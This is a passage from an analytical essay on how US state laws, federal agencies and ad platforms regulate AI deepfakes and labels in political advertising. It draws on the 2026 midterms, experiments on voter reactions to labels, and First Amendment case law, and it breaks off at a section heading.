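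Realism requirements also make the line between a ban and a labeling law less sharp than the national count suggests. Texas defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive", so a sponsor who puts a prominent AI label on the video has a good argument that it didn't intend to deceive anyone. In Minnesota, the sponsor could argue that a reasonable person who read the label would not believe the video. Neither law exempts labeled content, so both arguments might fail, but a label would probably still help a defendant.

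### What California changed in 2026

The California Legislature wrote *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) to be hard to circumvent. It covered any person or entity that knowingly distributed "an advertisement or other election communication" with deceptive content, and "other election communication" included unpaid messages about a candidate. The content had to be "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", or to falsely undermine confidence in the election result. Anyone who saw the deceptive content could sue.

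The replacement is narrower. According to the text on GovBuddy's *AB 502*, the window for fakes of candidates shrank from 120 days before the election to 30. Content must now be "material to a voter's electoral decisions" or to public confidence in the election. People who only saw the fake can no longer sue, but the person depicted, other candidates, committees and elections officials can.

The 2024 version exempted satire only if it carried a prescribed disclosure. AB 502 exempts content that a reasonable person would recognize as satire, with or without a disclosure. It separately exempts content with a notice such as "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The legislature joined these two conditions with "either", so on a literal reading, a sponsor could escape the ban by putting the notice on a fake that isn't satirical. A court might reject that reading.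 Even if it didn't, the sponsor would have to tell viewers, for the whole length of the video, that it had been manipulated, so the ban would become something close to a labeling rule.

California also kept a third, older rule, which since 2019 has restricted deceptive media of candidates within 60 days of an election unless the media carries a disclosure. The California Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026) describes AB 686, a companion bill signed on the same day as AB 502, as extending that rule's expiry date. A sponsor who avoids one of the three California rules may therefore still fall under another.

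### Federal inaction

In 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule on deceptive AI campaign ads. The FEC declined in September 2024, saying its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applied to any technology.

In July 2024, the Federal Communications Commission proposed that radio and television stations ask buyers of political ads whether the ads contained AI-generated content. If a buyer said yes, the station would have to tell its audience and note it in its public files. The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidates' ads, so an advertiser could not have avoided it by dropping the words "vote against." The rule could not have covered online ads, and the agency had not adopted it by the 2026 midterms.

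Congress has considered bills of both kinds. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, introduced in 2023, would have added an AI label to the disclaimers that federal law already requires on political ads. It never reached a floor vote. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill in the 2025–2026 Congress, would instead ban the knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates, according to Modern Action's *First Thing*. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push election deepfake legislation in 2027 if they won a majority.

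Some federal officials want to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision restricting state AI regulation, but the effort continued. In May 2026, Public Citizen complained that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to displace the state laws without replacing them with meaningful federal protections. Shapanka concluded in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that campaigns, vendors and AI developers had to manage the 2026 campaign with "outdated rules written for other problems".

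### How Meta and Google define a political ad

The largest advertising platforms have their own AI rules, which also depend on a category. Since November 2023, Google has required verified election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that realistically depicts people or events. In the United States, Google counts an ad as an election ad if it features a federal or state candidate or officeholder, a political party or a state ballot measure. An ad about a bill is outside the category if it features none of these.

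Meta announced a similar rule the same month for Facebook and Instagram, but its category includes ads on "social issues" such as guns, immigration and health, as well as ads about candidates and elections. The advertiser must disclose when realistic images, video or audio show a real person doing or saying something they did not, or show an event that never happened. If a sponsor dropped Senator Lee's name from an ad about immigration, the ad would leave Google's category but probably stay in Meta's.

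Both rules apply to paid ads and rely heavily on advertisers' own disclosures. YouTube has a separate label for ordinary uploads. The Texas Tribune found the notice "Altered or synthetic content" on a video showing Representative Jasmine Crockett and President Trump as babies, which few viewers could have mistaken for real footage.

### The six test ads under two laws

The clearest contrast is between AB 2355, which depends on a formal category of speaker, and Minnesota's ban, which depends mostly on what the fake looks like and why someone spread it. Suppose that Lee is a state senator up for re-election in November, that she did not consent to the ads, and that prosecutors can prove the intent Minnesota requires.

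| Ad | California AB 2355 | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| A: the opponent's campaign airs the AI video 20 days before the vote | Label required | Banned |
| B: a nonprofit airs it, ending "Call Senator Lee" | Label required only if the nonprofit is a committee | Banned |
| C: the nonprofit airs it 100 days before | Same as B | Banned |
| D: an unpaid supporter posts it and the campaign reposts it | No label required | Banned for both, if the campaign knew or was reckless |
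| E: a satirist's exaggerated version | No label required | Depends on how realistic it is |
| F: the campaign splices genuine recordings | No label required unless AI altered them | Banned |

The nonprofit's obligations under AB 2355 depend on whether ad B, taken in context, unambiguously urges a vote against Lee. An accusation aired 20 days before the vote probably does, but the nonprofit could dispute that, and it would have a stronger case for ad C, which airs in July.

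Ad C is illegal in Minnesota because the state holds its primary in August. Absentee voting for that primary begins in late June, more than 100 days before the November election. A law with the same wording might not cover ad C in a state with an earlier primary.

In ad D, the supporter is not a committee, and the campaign neither created the video nor was the first to publish it. A campaign in California could wait for supporters to make fakes and repost the useful ones without having to label them under AB 2355. If the campaign asked for a video in advance, a regulator might treat the campaign as the video's creator, but the regulator would need the kind of evidence that the FEC's lawyers sought in Montana.

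Minnesota's law has no express exemption for satire, so the satirist in ad E must rely on the exaggeration being obvious. A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and a convicted candidate for state or local office must forfeit the nomination or office. Minnesota's law covers the most test ads and therefore also puts the most pressure on speakers who are unsure what it prohibits.

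### How far premise 4 holds

Premise 4, that AI laws use the same kinds of trigger as campaign finance law, holds for many of the conditions that limit these laws. AB 2355 applies to political committees, Oregon's law uses part of the definition of an independent expenditure, and Louisiana's depends on an appeal to vote. Date windows are common and, like limits by medium and contest, have precedents in the 2002 federal category. Sponsors already know how to avoid these conditions because their lawyers have done so under the older rules.

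It does not hold for the realism test, the condition that does the most to limit which ads they cover in nearly all of them. In 1996, a sponsor could escape the wording test by dropping a phrase that added almost nothing to the ad. To escape a realism test, the sponsor has to make the fake less believable. If the ad is meant to convince voters that Lee said something she never said, then *e*, what the sponsor loses by changing the message, is close to the whole value of the ad. A sponsor that only wants to mock her loses much less, because an obvious cartoon can do that as well as a convincing fake. Most legislatures have chosen not to cover cartoons, which leaves that speech in a coverage gap.

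Technique is somewhere in between. A sponsor with real footage to cut can easily escape a statute that covers only AI, as in ad F, but escape is much harder if the statute covers any digital alteration.

Inherited triggers such as date windows may become more important as courts review these laws. After a court blocked AB 2839, California kept the realism test but shortened the window from 120 days before an election to 30. A sponsor can now avoid that ban by releasing a convincing fake of a candidate 31 days before the vote, although the older 60-day rule would still require a disclosure.

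## Whether AI ads in the 2026 midterms repeated the pattern

Premise 2 is that sponsors gain enough from leaving a category to justify the effort. For AI ads, that depends on how voters react to an AI label. A label doesn't stop a sponsor from using corporate money and doesn't expose its donors, so sponsors have reason to avoid it only if viewers hold it against the ad or whoever paid for it. Academics and political consultants have run experiments on this since 2024.

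### What an AI label costs the advertiser

Before the 2024 election, New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested labeled campaign ads in an online experiment. Its lead researcher, Scott Brennen, described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants watched two ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races, set in real districts. Each ad carried a label required by Michigan, one required by Florida, or no label. The researchers also varied whether the candidate seemed to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. Participants then rated the candidate's appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would share or flag it. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*.

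The labels lowered participants' ratings of candidates who used AI. Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers never noticed the label. Participants gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and candidates with no party, but not to candidates of the other party, whom they already rated poorly. Brennen thought this made the effects more important than their size suggests, because campaign ads do more to raise money and turn out supporters than to change anyone's vote.

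He had not expected the result for attack ads. Without a label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label lowered their view of the attacker but did not change their view of the target. This matters because campaigns were using AI almost exclusively in attack ads, as the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June.

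The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members make campaign ads, has reported a broader penalty from AI labels. Its foundation put the labels on a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers were more skeptical of a labeled message even when the video contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that noticeable labels made viewers pay closer attention but also made them less receptive. AAPC has lobbied for narrower AI rules, so it has an interest in showing that labels do harm, but its results are consistent with NYU's. AAPC also acknowledges in an event notice, *Disclosed But Not Understood*, that voters sometimes don't see the labels at all.

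Experiments with written messages have found no such loss. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people short arguments about public policies, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human had. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. The AI label made no significant difference, although nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. But older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

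*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a similar test in which participants discussed a policy with a chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw one. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the label's own effect at 0.06 points and could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it afterward, so the result can't be explained by people overlooking it. But a campaign in a close race would care about an effect much smaller than 3.7 points, so the experiment doesn't show that a campaign could add a label without losing support that matters.

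These findings may be compatible, because the researchers measured different things. The NYU team asked what viewers thought of the candidate behind the ad, while the other two teams asked what people thought of the policy. A label could hurt the person making an accusation without making the accusation less persuasive. If so, labels would hurt candidates more than super PACs or nonprofits, which are not on the ballot and which most viewers have never heard of. This is a guess, because the NYU ads came only from candidates.

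The chatbot study also found that people were less persuaded when they learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Its participants cared more about the speaker's purpose than about the technology. That fits what happened in 2012, when sponsors who had for years accepted a notice with their own name on it rewrote their ads to keep their donors private.

A sponsor also has to weigh any penalty from the label against what AI saves, and may still come out ahead if the penalty is small. Republican strategists told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). In 2024 AAPC reported research by Higher Ground Labs in which teams skilled with AI made ads as persuasive as those of teams working without it.

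A few sponsors in 2026 made the AI disclosure part of the joke. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad by Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, in which a fake Governor Josh Shapiro says, "This ad was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers." An ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, opened with text telling viewers that the campaign had asked AI what a truthful ad for Governor Kathy Hochul would look like.

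### The Wesleyan count of AI ads

The best data on what sponsors did in 2026 come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It published its first list of ads made or enhanced with AI on May 28 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The researchers found ads by following news reports, searching for AI labels and watching for deepfakes. By September they also included ads that their coders had flagged as probably containing AI, once the team had confirmed them. The list covers broadcast television, streaming television and online ads, and the spending figures are estimates by the ad-tracking company AdImpact.

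The September figures in the table come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The October figures come from two news articles, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

| Release | Ads found | Spending | Ads with an AI label | Ads from Republican or allied sponsors |
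|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% | 80% |
| October 15 (ads through October 11) | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% | 81% |

Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), published after the election, took its total from the journalism institute Poynter and attributed 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. But $187 million is under 3 percent of the more than $7 billion that the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) counted for all political ads by late October.

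The share of labeled ads may have fallen from 48 to 27 percent only because researchers got better at detecting unlabeled ones, rather than because sponsors learned to do without labels. Anyone can find a labeled ad by searching for the label's words, while researchers can find an unlabeled one only through a news story or a coder who spots it. The coders had barely started in May, so the first list would have contained too high a share of labeled ads. The same bias probably affects the later lists to a lesser degree, in which case the true share of AI ads with a label was below 27 percent. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), three scholars who study AI in politics, had already complained in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that limited data and poor disclosure made firm conclusions difficult.

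Sponsors also spent more on each unlabeled ad. In September, unlabeled ads made up 69 percent of the ads but 78 percent of the spending, an average of roughly $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $350,000 per labeled ad. This could reflect avoidance, if the sponsors with the most at stake also had the best lawyers. It could also simply reflect that the biggest buys go to US Senate races, which some state laws don't cover.

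The May and September releases sort sponsors by party but don't separate candidates from outside groups. They therefore can't show whether unlabeled ads shifted toward outside groups, as the campaign finance record would lead one to expect. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, attributed the party gap to attitudes. He told Fortune that Republican voters were more likely to respond neutrally or favorably to AI ads because their leaders had been outspoken in support of AI. Republican consultants are also more relaxed about disclosure. In an AAPC survey reported by FiftyPlusOne, 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic consultants said it would be ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not tell the public.

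### Why most of the ads had no label

Wesleyan found that 73 percent of the ads on its list had no label, but that figure does not measure how many broke the law. The list includes every ad in which the researchers detected AI, and Rogelberg notes that the uses range from a generated handshake in place of stock footage to a candidate's likeness. Florida requires a label for all of these uses, but Michigan, like most states with such laws, requires one only when the content is deceptive, so an unlabeled AI handshake is legal nearly everywhere.

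Whether an ad needed a label also depended on where it ran. The 220 ads ran in 34 states, and 31 states had AI election laws, so between 15 and 31 of the 34 had one. Ridout, Fowler and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute the many missing labels to the patchwork of state laws. A researcher could test this by comparing the share of labeled ads in states that require labels with the share in states that don't, and then comparing ads inside and outside each state's date window. Nobody appears to have published either comparison.

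The closest substitute is a pair of super PAC ads that Solender describes, both for US Senate races. In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, which is aligned with Senate Republicans, ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The ads didn't disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law doesn't require it. In Michigan, which does have a labeling law, Front Line Action ran an ad with a fabricated family photo of the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed. The ad disclosed in text and speech that its makers had used AI to create it "in whole or in part".

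Two ads from different sponsors can't establish a pattern, but the contrast between them is what one would expect if sponsors label ads only where the law requires it. The wording of the Michigan notice is close to Florida's label and much milder than the Michigan label that Brennen's team tested, which says that the video was "manipulated by technical means" and shows things nobody said or did. Brennen found that wording made a significant difference to viewers. Sponsors who must include a label will presumably choose the milder wording where the law allows it.

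### The Texas and Massachusetts ads

Several deepfakes targeted James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign arm, released one online in March. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes a fake Talarico who stands in front of a Texas flag and calls radicalized white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, then adds, "So true. So true." *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, by CNN's Dale, reports that the fake speaks to the camera for more than a minute and that the video carries a notice reading "AI GENERATED".

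On June 9, the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase of a second ad, which showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about gender transitions for minors. The ad drew on a real 2023 interview in which, PolitiFact found, Talarico said he loved the trans children who had come to the state capitol the day before to advocate for themselves. The campaign of his opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and says that God was non-binary.

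All three ads fall in a coverage gap because the Texas ban applies only to state-level races. Their sponsors did not have to change anything to avoid it. Even if the ban had covered the Senate race, it would still have missed the March and June ads, which ran months before its 30-day window opened. The NRSC's notice would also have helped it argue that it did not intend to deceive.

Like Citizens for Reform in 1996, Citizens for Sanity is a nonprofit with an uplifting name, and as a nonprofit it can usually keep its donors private. But the Texas deepfake law applies equally to nonprofits, parties and candidates, so a sponsor gains nothing under that law by moving an ad from one to another. According to the summaries in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of ad spending in the race between September 8 and September 27, while Paxton spent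 almost nothing. Campaign finance law, rather than AI law, explains why outside groups paid for most of the advertising.

In Massachusetts, Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running in the primary for governor, used AI to imitate Governor Maura Healey's voice in a radio ad. It was the most notable case in NBC's *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns, sparking big worries* (2026), which counted at least 15 campaign ads with AI content between November and late March. In February the Boston radio station WBUR described the ad as running in an "unregulated landscape". This is another coverage gap, and an unusually clear one, because there was no rule for the sponsor to design the ad around.

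The same ad would have raised a harder question in a state with a law. An imitated voice is realistic enough to fool a listener, and a radio ad has no visual flaws, such as strange hands or melting doors, for the listener to notice. But the Texas ban would not cover the ad in any race because the ban applies only to video.

### The Oregon investigation

Oregon is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who lost the May Republican primary in the state's 5th Congressional District, in one of the first investigations under its 2024 labeling law. He had posted AI videos of his rivals on Facebook without labels. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes one in which Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glow red and Bynum has claws. The video had more than 300,000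 views by early July.

On May 15, Mary Doyle, a Democrat running for a different congressional seat, asked the state to investigate. If a judge finds a violation, Lockwood could face a fine of up to $10,000. He denies breaking the law and says it is unconstitutional. In a written response to the state, he pointed to the law's exclusion for satire and parody, and seemed ready to argue that nobody could have mistaken the videos for real life.

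This is an alleged violation, and Lockwood has a good defense. Oregon requires a label only if a reasonable person would believe that the depiction shows a real individual, and commenters quickly pointed out that the videos were AI-generated. If he wins on this point, the case is an example of a gap in the law's coverage rather than a violation.

Lockwood's videos would count as avoidance only if he had made them grotesque to escape the label. There is no sign of that, and a candidate has obvious other reasons to show his opponents with claws and glowing eyes. By contrast, the president of Citizens for Reform testified that the group chose its words to stay clear of the reporting rules. A defense that a lawyer finds after a complaint arrives is much weaker evidence of what the sponsor intended.

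Another of Lockwood's posts appeared to show rioters in black clothing swarming Trump supporters in Portland. It could pass for news footage more easily than the Satanic ritual could, but it may not depict any identifiable person, and Oregon's law would not require a label if it doesn't. The state's other open investigation concerns whether a candidate for county commission used AI-generated images of herself.

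Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports a similar dispute in New York, where state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by the Republican campaign for governor because it allegedly lacked the required label. The candidate answered that the ad was satire. Satire may become the protected category that sponsors claim when someone challenges an ad, as issue advocacy was in the 1990s. The claim is often true, as it often was for issue ads.

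### Spencer Pratt's supporters

In the spring primary for mayor of Los Angeles, candidate Spencer Pratt attracted attention with slick AI videos that a supporter made. The best known showed Pratt as Batman and prominent California Democrats as out-of-touch elites. FiftyPlusOne reports that Pratt shared many such videos on his own social media pages.

This is almost exactly test ad D, so California's AB 2355 requires no label from a campaign that only reposts the video. The law would cover the supporter only if they spent enough to count as a committee, and someone with an AI subscription can make a striking video for very little money. California's older rule on deceptive media would also be hard to apply, because it concerns media spread with the intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters, and a video of Pratt in a cape probably doesn't deceive anyone.

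Axios classed the Pratt videos as memes rather than deepfakes, which would put them in a coverage gap. They would be avoidance if the campaign had asked its supporters for videos so that it would not have to label them, but neither VanderHart nor FiftyPlusOne reports that it did. The case matters more as an example to consultants, who could see that a campaign can benefit from AI videos it neither made nor paid for, much as consultants in 1994 could see what "Harry and Louise" had done with unregulated advertising.

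### The evidence for each way out

Shifting the spending or the speech to someone outside the rule is the most plausible form of avoidance in 2026. The Pratt videos show that this gap exists and that a campaign can benefit from it. Avoidance remains unproved because nobody has produced evidence like what investigators found in Montana, such as a consultant's notes or a chart of what campaigns wanted outsiders to say. The gap is also narrower than it was under campaign finance law, because most state AI laws apply to everyone, and AB 2355, which doesn't, still covers super PACs.

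No one has reported a sponsor dropping "vote against" from an ad to escape an AI law, and few of these laws would make that worthwhile. It is plausible that sponsors would exaggerate a fake so that it counts as satire, since two Republican candidates have already used satire as a defense. Sponsors who already meant to ridicule someone would lose little by doing this.

Sponsors bought most of their AI ads during the date windows, when state restrictions applied, rather than rushing to buy them beforehand. This is what one would expect of people who want to reach voters in October. FiftyPlusOne noted in June that in many states the restrictions would not begin until 60 or 90 days before the election, and called the period until then a free-for-all. Going by the Wesleyan totals, however, spending on known AI ads ran at about $4 million a week between late May and early September, and about $11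 million a week from then until October 11. If the post-election total of $187 million rests on the same method, spending in the last three weeks was about $15 million a week.

Labels did not become more common inside the windows either. The 60-day window that some states use opened on September 4, the day of the second Wesleyan release. The percentages in the September and October releases imply that only about 9 of the 56 ads added between them carried a label. That number should have been higher if sponsors had been running unlabeled ads early and adding labels once the law required them. It might be low because the ads ran in states that don't require labels, because they weren't deceptive, or because sponsors ignored the law. These figures don't support the idea that sponsors timed their ads to avoid labels, though some of the ads added in September had probably aired earlier.

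The evidence also doesn't show that sponsors chose a medium to avoid regulation. The NRSC put its Talarico deepfake online and Shortsleeve put his imitation of Healey on the radio, but no law in either state gave them a reason to prefer one medium to another. Sponsors' spending on AI ads rose from almost nothing in 2024 to $187 million. If labeling laws had been driving sponsors to conventional editing, that growth would at least have been slower in states with such laws, but no one has checked whether it was.

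The 2026 record contains no proven case of avoidance, but this is limited evidence that the pattern did not repeat. Establishing what Citizens for Reform had been doing took a Senate committee, FEC subpoenas and a witness's frank testimony, and no one has examined the 2026 sponsors that closely. Sponsors also took more than 15 years after *Buckley* to exploit the wording test on a large scale, while most of the AI laws were facing their first serious use in 2026. The midterms would count against a claim that sponsors avoid AI laws at once, but the premise here is only that they will do so eventually, and the midterms are an early and ambiguous test of that.

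### What has changed since the 1990s

Citizens for Reform had to raise money before it could reach anyone. Regulators could build rules around that need, which is why so many campaign finance triggers are dollar amounts. AI doesn't make airtime cheaper, and the ads on Wesleyan's October list still cost an average of about $620,000. But AI lets one person produce an expensive-looking video and post it for free, and Lockwood and Pratt both reached large audiences that way. A spending threshold is a poor trigger for this kind of speech, and an agency would struggle to monitor such speech under any trigger.

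The rules also never covered the sponsors of many of the most prominent ads in 2026. In 1996 one federal statute covered all federal races, so a group that wanted to attack Bill Yellowtail had to find a way around it. In 2026 the states wrote the AI rules, and several of them left federal candidates out, so Republicans attacking Talarico did not need a workaround. Evidence of avoidance is more likely to turn up in races for governor and state legislature, where the state laws clearly apply, but those races get less attention from the press.

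Penalties are weak for the sponsors who spend the most. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 is less than 2 percent of the average cost of an ad on the October list. Under the cost model, when the punishment is trivial, a sponsor can lose less by breaking the rule than by complying with it or working around it. The same fine would hurt an unsuccessful primary candidate like Lockwood far more than a national super PAC. Some states have harsher penalties, including jail in Minnesota and Texas, candidates in many states can sue, and sponsors might also fear bad press. Still, finding few workarounds in a state with small fines doesn't show that sponsors are complying, because they may be breaking the rule instead.

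The labeled fakes differ most from the earlier pattern. Citizens for Reform chose its wording to avoid having to disclose anything, while the NRSC put an "AI GENERATED" notice on an ad that the state's law did not cover. The NRSC may have been following social media platforms' rules, since *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that most platforms have their own disclosure requirements for political ads. Or it may have decided that using one notice everywhere was easier than studying 31 state laws. Either way, it apparently thought the label had little downside. The Senate Leadership Fund, also a national group with good lawyers, left the label off in Georgia, so it presumably saw some advantage in doing without one. But it didn't have to change its ad to avoid the label, so we can't tell whether it would have done so.

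For premise 2, the experiments and the ads together suggest that a label is a small disadvantage, which some sponsors prefer to avoid and others accept voluntarily. That is a much weaker motive for circumvention than the one behind the issue ads. It could grow if states required harsher wording, such as Michigan's "manipulated", or larger type.

Even if every sponsor had obeyed a labeling law, most of these ads would still have aired. In a survey by the AAPC's foundation, which Greenwood reported in October, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But most of the states with laws require only a disclosure. Ridout thinks voters who recognize an ad as AI may still be influenced by its misinformation. If he is right, a sponsor in those states has little reason to look for a way around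 the label.

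## What the First Amendment allows: bans, AI labels and sponsor reporting

Most states with AI election laws require a label instead of banning the ad, and a label is easier to defend in court. Judges consider what a law requires or forbids as well as which speech it covers. Suppose a legislature wants to act against ad A, in which a rival campaign airs a fake video of Senator Lee. It could ban the video, or require the campaign to label it or file a report about it. Even if all three laws used the same definition of a covered ad, a court might well strike down the ban and uphold the reporting rule, while its ruling on the label would be the hardest to predict.

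### How closely courts examine each duty

A ban removes the speech altogether, so judges apply strict scrutiny. Under that standard, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporate election spending in *Citizens United*. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked AB 2839, California's 2024 ban on election deepfakes, because the state could have used less restrictive means.

Reporting to an agency doesn't change the ad. The sponsor has to do some paperwork and may lose donors who don't want their names made public. Courts therefore apply exacting scrutiny. Judges check that the rule fits an important interest and that the interest is strong enough to justify the actual burden on speakers, as the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court did in *No on E v. David Chiu* (2023). The government doesn't have to prove that it chose the least restrictive rule, which strict scrutiny would require.

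A compelled statement inside the ad falls between a ban and a reporting requirement. The sponsor can still run the ad but must give part of it to words the government wrote. When those words name the people behind an election ad, courts usually apply exacting scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to sponsor disclaimers in *Citizens United*. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to other required statements outside ordinary commerce. Whether an AI label survives may depend on which line of cases a judge follows.

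### Sponsor reporting after 2010

The Supreme Court made exacting scrutiny somewhat tougher in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to disclose the names of their largest donors confidentially to the attorney general. Officials collected these lists from tens of thousands of charities but almost never used them to start an investigation, and they had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential filings on a public website. Some of the challengers' supporters had faced bomb threats and stalking. Six justices struck down the rule for every charity, including those whose donors had nothing to fear, because the state was collecting far more than it needed.

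The six disagreed on the standard. Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices chose exacting scrutiny, Justice Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, and Justices Alito and Gorsuch left the question open. The three dissenters also applied exacting scrutiny, so a majority of the Court supported it.

Opponents of disclosure argued that the decision had set a stricter standard for election rules too. The judges in *No on E* rejected that reading. Their case concerned a San Francisco rule aimed at a familiar way of avoiding disclosure. California already required committees to name their top donors in their ads, but a donor could stay out of the ad by giving to a second committee, which passed the money on. In 2019 the city's voters required many committees to name their top three donors of $5,000 or more. If one of those donors was itself a committee, the ad also had to name that committee's top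 two donors.

The plaintiffs' committee had raised $15,000 from three donors. Its print ads would have had to name, among others, a group that had given $468,800 to one of those donors. The committee's founder calculated that reading the notice aloud would take up all of a 30-second video ad and more than half of a 60-second one. The city promised not to enforce the rule where the notice would take up most of an ad, and later wrote exemptions for small and short ads.

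With those ads set aside, the Ninth Circuit held that the challengers were unlikely to win. It reasoned that committees often hide behind misleading names, so voters have an interest in knowing who is paying beyond the group named on the ad. It also held that the city could require a notice in the ad itself, because far fewer people would look up the information in a database. The challengers offered two declarations about reluctant donors, but the judges wanted evidence that donors were actually deterred.

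Nine judges thought the full court should have reheard the case. Judge Collins made a strong comparison with a soda ad case, in which the same court had struck down a health warning that took up 20 percent of the ad. This notice could take up 35 percent of a political ad, which is supposed to receive more protection. The majority answered that voters need to know who funds an ad more than soda buyers need a warning, and that the notice was long because of the donors' names. In a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, *No on E v. Chiu*, Sherman (2024) argued that the best social science finds no meaningful public benefit from such notices. The Court declined to hear the case.

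The Ninth Circuit followed its own earlier reasoning in *Smith v. Helzer* (2024), upholding an Alaska law that required donors to report certain gifts themselves and ads to name donors. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on party spending also treated disclosure as one of the tools that make harsher limits unnecessary. Reformers can therefore write quite broad reporting rules, and judges will accept closing a loophole as a reason for them.

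### What the government can make a speaker say

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever issued it, and the state fined her $100. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It treated her decision to remain anonymous as part of the content of her speech, and thought a stranger's name would do little to help readers judge her argument. The Court left in place the reporting rules it had upheld in *Buckley*, because a report of spending reveals less than a signature on every leaflet.

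A required disclosure can fail First Amendment review even if it is true and short. California required unlicensed pregnancy centers, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to disclose in their ads that they had no medical license. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court noted that a billboard reading "Choose Life" would need an extra 29 words in as many as 13 languages. It found that the state had not shown the notice addressed a real problem. The Court also distrusted the law because it burdened such a narrow group of speakers. The law covered a center that offered pregnancy tests but not a shop across the street that sold nonprescription contraceptives.

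A disclosure rule can fail even when the statement goes in a government file instead of the ad. California required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content. The state called this a transparency measure, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit found that the reports would make companies reveal their opinions on bitterly contested subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny, and the rule failed. Campaign finance reports therefore seem to get lighter review because they contain names and amounts of money.

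Whether a reporting rule is constitutional also depends on who has to comply. After Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites with at least 100,000 monthly visitors to publish who had bought each political ad and keep records for state inspectors. In *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit found that the law failed even exacting scrutiny as applied to newspapers. A campaign that has to file a report will keep advertising because it still wants to win, but a newspaper accepts political ads for the revenue and can avoid the rules by refusing them. Google had already stopped taking state and local election ads in Maryland. The challenge did not cover the parallel rules for ad buyers.

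California later went further with AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge based the decision on the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, so it offers little guidance on labels that sponsors must add.

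### Is an AI label a sponsor disclaimer?

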